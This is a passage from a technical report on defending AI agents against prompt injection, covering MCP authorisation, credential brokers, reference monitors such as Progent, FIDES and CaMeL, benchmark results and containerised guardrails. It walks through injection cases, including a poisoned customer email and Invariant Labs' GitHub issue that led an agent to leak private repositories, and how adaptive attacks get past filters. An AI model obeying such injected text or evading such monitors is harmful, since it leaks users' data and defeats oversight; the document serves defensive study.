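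MCP's current authorisation rules date from 28 July 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes and stresses that they apply established OAuth practice rather than a new approach. One change requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names one. This is meant to prevent a malicious server from obtaining codes or tokens that an honest one issued.

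Authorisation is optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). If a remote server uses it, the client must name that server when requesting a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for anything else. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token to another API and requires it to use a separate token there. Otherwise, the second API's log might attribute the request to the wrong program, and a token stolen from one service might work at another.

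The separate token can create a new confused deputy. Suppose the shop's MCP server connects to the order database with an administrator's token. The assistant's token may cover only customer 20931, but the database will return any customer's orders, so the MCP server has to enforce the limit. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised how servers authenticate to the services behind them, and that developers often write their own solutions. MCP's *Security Best Practices* lists a related error, in which a server relies on a token's scopes without adding its own authorisation logic.

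An MCP client should begin with few scopes. If the assistant attempts something its token does not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scopes, and the client can then ask the user to approve them. If the poisoned email made the assistant request an export of customer records, the employee would see a request for approval and could refuse it. But South warns that people who face many such requests start approving them by reflex. The Model Context Protocol lets a client that acts on its own behalf give up instead of asking for approval, and the shop could configure its assistant to do the same.

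When a client asks for more scopes, it should request the new ones together with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. An assistant that starts with `orders:read` and later needs `refunds:create` and `mail:send` therefore ends up with a token for all three, and still has it when it opens the next stranger's email. A shop that wants one token per email has to discard the accumulated token each time.

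The Model Context Protocol guidance says that if the server's first response doesn't name any scopes, the client should request every scope the server publishes. This is because a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes it needs, so the user and the authorisation server should decide. The guidance also warns developers against publishing every possible scope and against wildcards such as `files:*`.

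Many servers fall well short of these rules. Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29.00% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

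Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. They tested only servers that let clients register automatically and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls, so the sample was not random and probably missed many of the better-protected servers. The tests also checked whether an attacker could obtain access, not whether the tokens were narrower than an administrator's. The study predates the July 2026 rules, but a new specification does not update servers that are already running. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may have fallen behind.

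The rules also assume that a person is present. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), who lead the protocol's maintenance, acknowledge that MCP authorisation is designed for a user to approve access in a browser, while requests increasingly come from agents whose user is absent or that delegate to other agents. They plan to finalise support for DPoP and define a standard way to handle agent identity and delegation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which asked for comments on how to apply existing standards and set no requirements.

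### Credential brokers

Even a narrow token is a secret, and the model does not need to read it. A credential broker keeps the token out of the model's text and the agent's process. The agent's code asks for a connection by name, such as "orders". The broker checks that the request is going to the address registered for that connection, adds the credential and forwards the request. The agent receives only the response. South describes a gateway that accepts a detailed agent token and replaces it with the simple API key that an older service expects, and a broker can also do this.

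Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the exposure of a credential into five stages. At the shop, these could be:

1. **Introduction:** a developer pastes the key for the orders API into the assistant's prompt.
2. **Propagation:** the software copies the key into conversation histories, logs and error reports.
3. **Trigger:** an injected email, or an ordinary mistake by the model, leads the assistant to reveal or misuse the key.
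4. **Execution:** the orders API carries out whatever the key permits.
5. **Persistence:** the attacker goes on using the key from another computer until someone revokes it.

A broker prevents the first two stages if no reusable secret ever reaches the model or the agent's code, because the attacker then has no key to steal. The fourth stage can still happen, because an injected assistant can have the broker make a harmful request that the credential allows.

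### A vendor's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues, who work at Corvic AI, tested their own product, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments with code inside the sandbox where the company's agents execute programs. The code was connected to FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in one experiment and to GitHub in the other. They specified the expected result of each probe in advance.

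All 16 probes gave the expected security result. Code that contained no credential made an authenticated request to GitHub. This check was needed because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request as the code had prepared it. They also contacted three echo services, which return a copy of whatever they receive, and none had received the credential. Requests timed out when sent to the internal addresses where two cloud providers issue credentials to their machines.

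The FRED connection failed because the vault sent the secret in the request header, whereas FRED requires it in the URL. The failure does not appear among the 16 results because no secret leaked and the researchers had decided to score security separately from function. They report it as evidence that storing credentials centrally does not guarantee a correct configuration.

The experiments support only the claim that the vault kept the tested credentials from the tested code at the time of the tests. The researchers did not test redirected requests or a connected service that an attacker had taken over. They also did not attack an agent with prompt injections, and they call such a test the most valuable next step.

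They also scored eight threats with and without the vault by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. Five of them were:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| An attacker finds a credential in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| An attacker reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
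| A connection has excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |

These scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that the vault halves the risk. The order of the results is more informative. The score for excessive permissions improves least because the vault does not change what the outside service allows, so a token that can delete records can still delete them when the broker sends it. The score for indirect injection falls further, but Kenney and colleagues explain that such an attack targets the agent's choice of action, which the vault does not control.

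A broker also puts many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite the case of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 it disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for their applications, and it advised affected users to replace their credentials. A shop that uses a broker still benefits from short-lived, narrow tokens, because an attacker who broke into the broker could do less with them.

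### Replacing customer data with surrogates

Data tokenisation applies a similar idea to the information the assistant handles. Before the model reads a record, a program might replace the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 with the surrogate `card_7Q2F` and store the pair in a separate vault. The model can put `card_7Q2F` in a refund request, and the payment service looks up the real number. If an injection makes the model reveal everything it has read, the attacker gets the surrogate, which is useless without access to the vault.

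Replacing sensitive values with placeholders works only when the model can do its task without knowing the values. For example, the assistant cannot tell from `address_K81D` whether a customer lives on an island with slower delivery, although the shop could supply that fact separately. Free text is harder to protect because the program can replace only the details it recognises as sensitive, and it may miss an illness that a customer mentions while explaining why a parcel is urgent.

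A reply that confirms a delivery address has to contain the real address, so the mail service must look it up and replace the surrogate with it before sending. If it does this for every outgoing message, an assistant compromised by prompt injection can put another customer's surrogate in an email to the attacker, and the mail service will fill in that customer's address. The lookup therefore needs its own permission check, which compares the owner of the data with the recipient of the email.

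## What can an attacker still do with a valid token, and can checks on each call prevent it?

The shop's assistant has to read orders, issue refunds and send replies, so even its narrowest useful tokens allow all three. An attacker can use an injected instruction to misuse each permission without exceeding it.

### Harm within the token's scope

Like Gmail, GitHub has broad scopes. Programmers store code there in collections called repositories, and the `repo` scope of a classic token covers every private repository its owner can open. GitHub also offers tokens limited to selected repositories, but the user has to know in advance which ones the agent will need.

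Agents also tend to have more tools than any one task requires. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in the AgentDojo benchmark has about 20 tools on average, and a task takes about 3.5 steps. In the paper's own benchmark, also called AgentDyn, an agent has about 33 tools and a task takes about seven steps. Even if every step used a different tool, roughly four-fifths of the tools would go unused in a typical task. The share could be quite different in real businesses, since both benchmarks are simulated, but an attacker can use an injection to try any of the idle tools.

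Even a permission that the task needs can cause harm if a call has the wrong arguments. The assistant needs `send_email` to answer customers, but the same function can send an order history to a stranger. Whether a call is safe depends on the recipient, the content and the reason for sending it, and a scope such as `mail:send` specifies none of these.

Two operations that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. An assistant that reads a customer's address and then sends a polite email may have leaked the address. The token permits both operations, and the database and the mail service each receive only one of them.

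### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company, demonstrated such a combination in May 2025. Its researchers connected an agent to GitHub's MCP server, using a token that covered a user's public and private repositories. They put an injection in an issue, a discussion thread that anyone can open on a public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the injection, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in the public one.

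GitHub's servers worked as designed. The token allowed its holder to read private repositories and write to public ones, and no rule covered moving text from one to the other. A token for the public repository alone would have prevented the leak. A rule limiting the agent to one repository per session would also have prevented it, even with the broad token.

### Rules about combinations

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who had coined the term "prompt injection", described a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, because the agent holds no private data, never reads the attacker's text, or cannot send anything out.

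In October 2025, Meta turned this idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a file or paying a refund.

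| Version of the shop's assistant | Reads strangers' text | Reaches private data | Changes things or sends messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts answers from the public returns policy for staff to send | Yes | No | No |
| Emails a manager the daily sales figures from the database | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full assistant breaks the rule. The shop could split it into several agents, but any agent that receives a stranger's text from another agent is exposed to it too. Narrow tokens help more. If the assistant starts a new session for each email and can read only the sender's orders, the only private data an attacker could steal by emailing it is their own.

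An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. One that reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds, but has no access to private data, could still give away money. The rule helps find dangerous designs quickly, but the shop still has to decide which individual refunds and messages to allow.

### A monitor between the agent and its tools

The necessary component is a reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It is a checker that every action must pass, that the checked program cannot alter, and that is small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues use these requirements to compare recent defences for agents, most of which put a monitor between the agent and its tools.

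For the shop, the first requirement means the assistant must have no route to the database or mail service except through the monitor. The second means the monitor must run where the assistant's code cannot change it. The third favours a short program with fixed rules over a language model, because nobody can check how a language model would respond to every possible email.

Unlike the checks inside each API, such a monitor handles the calls to all of them, so it could record that the assistant has read a customer's order and apply stricter rules to the next message. However, many monitors check each call separately and keep no such record.

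### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet stated conditions, such as a maximum amount, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. Progent checks the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks the call if no rule matches. The developer can set Progent to respond to a blocked call by ending the run, asking the user or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else.

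Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 10482213, a kettle that cost £60. In simplified notation, the rule for the refund tool could be:

```
allow issue_refund
  when order_id == "10482213" and amount_pence <= 6000
  fallback: return "This case does not permit that refund."
```

If this were the only rule, Progent would decide as follows:

| Requested call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refund £60 on order 10482213 | Allowed |
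| Refund £60 on order 10482214 | Blocked: wrong order |
| Refund £90 on order 10482213 | Blocked: above the limit |
| Email customer records to an outside address | Blocked: no rule allows it |

Unlike a format check, this rule accepts only the order number in the current case. But it also checks each call separately and would allow the same £60 refund ten times, so the refund service has to count refunds itself.

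### Changing the rules during a task

Writing new rules by hand for every request is impractical, so Progent has a language model write them. The model first sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It can derive useful limits from "refund order 10482213", but it can infer very little from "answer this morning's emails" about which refunds will be necessary. Progent therefore lets the model propose changes to the rules as the agent gathers more information.

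These proposals are risky because the model may have read the attacker's text by then. Progent uses a solver, a program that tests logical formulas, to compare the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the set of allowed calls, such as lowering the refund limit from £60 to £40. Changes that expand it, such as raising the limit to £90 or allowing a new email recipient, need approval. An injection may lead the model to propose a bad rule, but it cannot change how the solver classifies the proposal, so the set of allowed calls cannot grow unless a person or an automatic setting approves the change.

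On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user. Without any updates to the initial rules, attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it read any untrusted text.

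The Progent paper leaves out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another. Progent cannot stop such attacks, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. It cannot stop the refund for the intact kettle for the same reason.

An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), adds that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that an injection in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver detects such a relaxation, but this helps only if the approver then refuses it.

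### Following an address from the email to the send

Progent checks a value but does not record where it came from. If a rule lets the assistant email any address, because customers sometimes ask for a reply to their work address, Progent cannot distinguish an address in the shop's own records from one an attacker supplied. Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels that stay with the data as it moves.

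Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that uses two labels. An integrity label records whether a value is trusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. When the software combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, if staff and customer 20931 may read one order, and staff and customer 20932 may read another, only staff may read a message that contains both:

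{staff, 20931} ∩ {staff, 20932} = {staff}

The monitor would therefore refuse to send that message to either customer.

Labels become restrictive with a language model. Any part of the model's input could affect its output, so once it has read an untrusted email, the software has to label everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted. If sending a message requires a trusted decision, the assistant could read the email but never answer it.

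FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted content from the planner, the main model that chooses the tool calls. The planner sees a variable name in place of the text. It can pass the variable to another tool, or ask a second model without tools to extract something from it. Suppose the shop's assistant plans to reply to whatever address the customer asks for, and the poisoned email gives the attacker's:

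| Step | What happens to the address |
|---|---|
| The software fetches the email | It labels the body, including the address, as untrusted |
| The planner continues its work | It sees the variable name and not the address |
| The second model extracts the reply address | The software stores the result in a new variable, also labelled untrusted |
| The planner requests `send_email` with that variable as recipient | The monitor finds an untrusted recipient and blocks the call |

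The same rule can allow untrusted text in the message body, so the assistant can quote a customer's question in its reply. But the monitor would also block the reply if an honest customer asked for it to go to their work address. It checks only where an address came from, and the customer's work address and the attacker's address both came from an email.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it. For the shop, the program might be:

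```python
email = fetch_email(message_id)
customer = find_customer(email.sender)
orders = get_orders(customer.id)
reply = ask_isolated_model("Answer the question", email.body, orders)
send_email(to=customer.address, body=reply)
```

The email cannot add a line to this program. An injection could change the wording of `reply`, but the recipient comes from the customer's record. The interpreter also tracks each value's origin and permitted readers and checks them before every tool call, in case the program itself sends data to the wrong place.

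### What labels prevent and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections, while FIDES carried out 21 without its policy checks and none with them. The researchers corrected these counts by hand because the benchmark's scorer had counted some blocked or permitted actions as successful attacks.

The zero result depends on correct labels. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but the shop would not have that information about its own attackers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that one version of FIDES treats unlabelled values as trusted, so untrusted data can pass as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

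The checks also stopped legitimate work. The figures are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the loss in three of the four groups. It made results worse in the travel group, because the policies already allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a model that reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

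Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL stops every leak. FIDES blocks direct transfers of protected data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer a little from its choices. For example, if the agent replies only to customers with an open order, a reply reveals that the customer has one. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system.

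### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a model that its developers had not used. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with freely available weights, and the same model wrote Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and combined them with every attack in the group. They also wrote an adaptive attack aimed at the model that updates the rules. These are the averages of three runs:

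| Type of task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

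Progent prevented most of the attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. That may be because the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey.

The loss of useful work is harder to dismiss. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, yet the agent completed only half as many tasks with Progent. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues found little loss when they used GPT-4o to write the rules, so poor rules written by a small model may explain much of the difference.

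The three runs used the same tasks and settings, so their close agreement shows that the test is repeatable, not that the result would hold for other models or attacks. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and its authors work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. They tried one adaptive template and call the comparison with broken filters suggestive, not conclusive. They did not test an attack that reaches its goal using only calls the rules allow.

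### Adaptive attacks on ten defences

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of ten defences on five models. A language model wrote the injections and revised them over six rounds. Its only feedback was the number of attempts that had succeeded, and it was not told which defence was in place. This matches the shop attacker's position more closely than tests in which the attacker sees a filter's scores.

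With no defence, 52.4% of the attacks against GPT-4o-mini succeeded on the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 7.7% with Progent. Progent was one of five defences that had kept the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attack close to zero on that model. Revising the attacks restored some success against the other four, but not against Progent. The success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter, and from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan.

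Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. Progent reduced completion of these tasks by at most seven percentage points. The researchers also tested ROPE, which blocks a sensitive argument if its value came from untrusted content, and report strong protection with a similarly small loss of completed tasks. Several of them developed ROPE, so an outside test would be useful.

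The results support Narisetty and colleagues' suggestion that a monitor with fixed rules is harder to beat than a filter. Better wording can get a text past a filter, but it cannot make the monitor allow a call that its rules block. However, six rounds is a small effort. Ma and colleagues also optimised their attacks against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real configuration might do better.

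### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo may underestimate what monitors cost. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading something. In AgentDyn, every one of the 60 tasks requires this, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a website's request to log in before paying. These are the results without an attack, followed by attack success under a fixed attack:

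| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security record here means little, because the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL has to write its program before the agent reads the instruction that determines the next step. Progent can change its rules, but Li and colleagues found that the rule-writing model made mistakes when it had many tools to consider. The mistakes accumulated over a long task until Progent blocked almost everything useful.

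Li and several colleagues also developed DRIFT, which kept more of the agent's usefulness than the other two systems. They designed the benchmark around tasks that fixed plans handle badly. Still, when Ma and colleagues ran Progent on the same tasks with two other models, it completed fewer than 7% of them. They left out CaMeL because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks.

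The shop's work lies between the two benchmarks because its assistant handles varied emails but has few tools, and most cases are questions about parcels, returns or refunds. A developer could write rule templates for these cases once and have ordinary code fill in the customer, the order and the price. No model would then have to write new rules for each email, but an unusual request would match no template and would have to go to staff.

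### When the email has to determine the action

A customer's email has to be able to trigger a refund. The most cautious information-flow policy forbids this because untrusted text would influence a payment. Costa and colleagues found that in over 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were on tasks of this kind. In those cases, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the policy blocked the payment those instructions required.

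An undefended agent is also most vulnerable on these tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they left the agent to work out. With the fixed attack and no defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out 43.3% of injections when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to find a detail such as the amount, and 87.5% when the content determined the whole action. The last figure comes from only 24 test cases, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern.

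FIDES partly solves this problem with typed values, like those in Jacob and colleagues' barrier. If a user asks for meeting requests to be added to a calendar, the second model answers only yes or no to whether an email contains one, and the planner uses that answer to decide whether to create an event. The event's details still come from the email.

The shop can handle refunds in the same way. The second model reports an order number and a reason, and ordinary code checks that the sender placed the order less than thirty days ago and that the shop has not already refunded it. An attacker can still falsely claim that a kettle is broken, as any dishonest customer can, and the shop can deal with both by asking for a photograph, requiring the kettle back or limiting refunds per customer.

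Fixed choices still fail for requests that the developer did not anticipate. Nobody has established which of these requests an agent can carry out securely, and Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

### Misleading text without a forbidden call

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to summarise the week's complaints, and an injection in one email makes it leave out reports of an overheating kettle. The assistant is allowed to read the emails and send the summary to the manager, so checks on each call would not stop it. The manager then makes a bad decision based on the incomplete summary.

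None of the three systems is designed to prevent this. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text output from Progent's scope, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers do the same. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the second model in FIDES return an empty summary. They suggest that a stricter policy could require the content of a message to be trusted too. That would prevent the attack, but also stop the assistant from sending any summary of customers' emails.

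The shop can reduce the damage by having ordinary code add facts the model cannot change, such as the number of complaints about each product and links to the original emails. A manager who sees a count of eleven complaints about kettles and a summary that mentions none has a reason to check the emails. This helps only with things code can count, so it would not reveal that the summary had made a serious complaint sound trivial.

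### Human approval

All of these systems can pass a doubtful action to a person for approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, manual approval reduced attack success against Progent on AgentDojo to 0%. They assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address, so the result may not hold for busy staff.

Only 6% of Progent's rule updates in those tests were expansions that needed approval. But if one in twenty of the shop's 10,000 daily emails led to a request, staff would have 500 a day to review, nearly all of them harmless. They would probably start approving by reflex, as South warns. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and warn that attackers can also try to deceive the reviewer directly.

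If the assistant writes the explanation in an approval request, an injection can influence it. The shop's own code should therefore display the exact recipient, amount and data, and flag anything unusual, such as an address that does not match the customer's account. Staff can judge "send order history to an address not on file" much more easily than a paragraph about why the assistant needs to send it.

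This works only if staff receive few approval requests. The shop could let code approve refunds below £20 that pass every check, and ask staff only about larger refunds or new recipients. An attacker could then collect many small refunds, so automatic approvals would need a daily limit.

### Blocking by default

A monitor needs a rule for calls that its developer did not foresee. If it allows them, the developer has to list every harmful call in advance, including harmful arguments and combinations. With ten functions, there are 90 ways to call two different ones in sequence. If the monitor blocks unforeseen calls, the developer has to list only what the assistant is supposed to do.

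Mistakes are also easier to find and correct under default denial. If the monitor wrongly blocks a call, a customer waits for an answer and staff can find the refused call in the log. If it wrongly allows one, the log shows an ordinary successful call, and the shop may not learn of the theft for months.

But few businesses would keep an assistant that failed as often as Progent-protected agents did on AgentDyn. Staff might approve every expansion or replace the exact rules with broad ones, and the monitor would then protect very little.

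Default denial blocks more legitimate calls when the work is less predictable. A general assistant that books travel, edits documents and manages code will constantly need calls that nobody listed. The shop's assistant performs the same few operations thousands of times a day, so its developers can test the rules on past emails and add any that are needed to allow legitimate cases before they switch the monitor on.

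## What does putting a guardrail or an agent in a container isolate?

A monitor with good rules still fails if the agent's code can edit those rules or contact the mail service directly. Containers can help prevent both. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it apart from other programs on the same computer. "Containerised guardrail" can mean that the guardrail runs in its own container so that the agent cannot alter it, or that the agent's code and tools run in a container or another sandbox, which limits what they can reach outside it.

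### Both designs in the support assistant

The sandbox holds only the program that builds the model's input and carries out its tool calls. The model usually runs on a provider's computers and still reads every email, so the sandbox doesn't stop it from following injected instructions.

A shop that used both designs would handle an email like this:

1. The assistant's program, running in a sandbox, fetches the email.
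2. The program sends the email and the developer's instructions to a gateway, a server that all traffic to the model has to pass through.
3. The gateway hands the text to the guardrail, which runs in its own container. If the guardrail rejects the text, the gateway returns a refusal and the model never receives the email.
4. The model replies with a tool call, which the guardrail can also check before the gateway returns it.
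5. The program carries out the call. Its connection to the orders API or the mail service leaves the sandbox through a proxy, which forwards connections only to approved destinations.

If the program opens an attachment or runs code that the model has written, it does so inside the sandbox too.

### A guardrail as its own service

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit can run as a service of this kind. NVIDIA's *Managing NeMo Guardrails* describes the service as running between the application and the model, where it can change prompts before they reach the model and responses before they reach the user. The service has its own network address and reads its configuration from a separate storage directory.

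NVIDIA's *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on GKE with Inference Gateway Integration* explains how to attach the guardrail service to a gateway on Google's platform for running containers. A sidecar, which is a helper program that runs beside the guardrail, intercepts the gateway's traffic. The guardrail then sends the text to two 8-billion-parameter safety models, which run as separate services. One checks whether the text is unsafe and the other whether it is on topic. If the text fails either check, the user gets a fixed refusal.

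The example configuration lists 23 categories of unsafe content, such as violence and malware, but not prompt injection. A shop that copied it would have a well-isolated filter that was not configured to detect injections. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* begins with a test configuration that would also need adapting, because it blocks any message containing a person's name or an email address and would therefore reject almost every email that a customer signs.

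A guardrail that runs separately is easier to update. The shop can change a rule without changing the assistant, and Red Hat's service redeploys automatically when its configuration changes. A company with several assistants can also apply one policy to all of them at the gateway, as Google Cloud's *Customize GKE Inference Gateway configuration* notes, but a mistake in that policy then affects every assistant.

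### Does the service meet the reference monitor's conditions?

A reference monitor has to check every action, be protected from tampering by the program it checks, and be small enough to verify. Running a filter in a separate container mainly helps protect it from tampering. If the filter is a library inside the assistant's program, an attacker who gets code running in that program could switch the filter off. A filter in its own container has its own memory and files, which makes this harder.

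The shop also has to protect the filter's configuration. Anyone with the right permission on the container platform can edit it, so the assistant's identity must not have that permission. Aurelius and Vitruvius, in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, advise giving agents no access to the software that manages the containers. Red Hat's service can hold several configurations, such as a strict one and a lenient one, and a request can specify which to use. The shop should fix that choice outside the assistant's program so that the program can't select its own rules.

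The guardrail can check only traffic that passes through the gateway. If the assistant's program can connect directly to the model or the mail service, it can bypass the guardrail, so the shop has to block direct network connections. For example, it can configure the model's server to accept requests only from the gateway.

The ordinary route may also have gaps. Red Hat warns that the service's chat function may change or drop parts of a request, and suggests calling the model and the guardrail separately for features such as tool calling. The assistant's program then has to submit each email to the guardrail itself, and nothing checks the email if the program omits that step. Red Hat also offers a version that checks tool calls at a gateway, which would remove this dependence on the program, but labels it a preview and does not recommend it for production.

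A gateway may also check only some of the traffic. In an example configuration in the documentation for agentgateway, a gateway for agents' traffic, the guardrail receives the agent's tool call requests but not their results. If the shop's assistant fetches emails with a tool, the poisoned email arrives as a result, so the shop would need to have the guardrail check results too.

A semantic filter is too complex to meet the third condition, wherever it runs. A container protects the filter's process but doesn't change how the filter classifies text, so an injection that gets past a filter inside the assistant's program will also get past the same filter in a container.

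### Delay and failure

Each check adds a trip across the network to the time the filter takes. The gateway vendor TrueFoundry reduces the delay by running the input check at the same time as the model and cancelling the model's request if the check fails. If the judge takes 3.9 seconds and the model takes 5, the wait falls from 8.9 seconds to 5, the longer of the two. This is safe for the shop provided the gateway holds back the model's tool call until the check has finished.

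Checking the output delays a reply that a chat interface would otherwise display as the model writes it. In NVIDIA's example, the service collects 200 tokens before each check. If the model produces 50 tokens a second, the user waits four seconds for the first words. Smaller batches shorten the wait but require more checks.

The gateway also needs a rule for when the guardrail crashes or takes too long. It can fail open, which lets traffic through unchecked, or fail closed, which refuses traffic until the guardrail works again. Suppose the guardrail is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the shop receives 10,000 emails a day. About ten emails a day would then go unchecked if the gateway fails open, or have to wait if it fails closed. A customer who emails can wait a few minutes, so the shop should fail closed for email, but the choice is harder for live chat.

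Ten unchecked emails can be more than a small risk because outages are not always random. An attacker who can overload the guardrail could send the injection while it is down, and a gateway that fails open would pass it on.

Operators sometimes choose to fail open because the filter cannot process part of their traffic. An older version of Google Cloud's *Configure an extension to call a Google service* told operators who used both streamed and ordinary responses to set the gateway to fail open, because Google's filter, Model Armor, could not check streamed responses in this setup. The streamed responses then passed unchecked. The gateway vendor API7 describes a more cautious rule for tool results that its gateway cannot read. The gateway withholds such a result if any output guardrail is set to fail closed. If all of them are set to fail open, it returns the result and records that it bypassed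 the check.

Running several copies of the guardrail makes outages rarer. Red Hat's service starts with one copy unless the operator asks for more. It uses the open-source NeMo Guardrails server, without the proprietary features of NVIDIA's licensed version (Red Hat, 2026). NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Microservice for Production* recommends the licensed version for production because the open-source server does not support high availability by default. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this recommendation, but availability does matter if the gateway fails closed, because requests are then blocked whenever the guardrail is down.

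### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The second design isolates the agent. How well it does so depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which programs ask to open files, start processes or use the network. These requests are system calls. An ordinary Linux container has no kernel of its own and uses that of the host, the computer it runs on. Three features of the host's kernel restrict the container:

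- **Namespaces** give the container its own view of processes, files and network connections, so a program inside it cannot list or address those outside.
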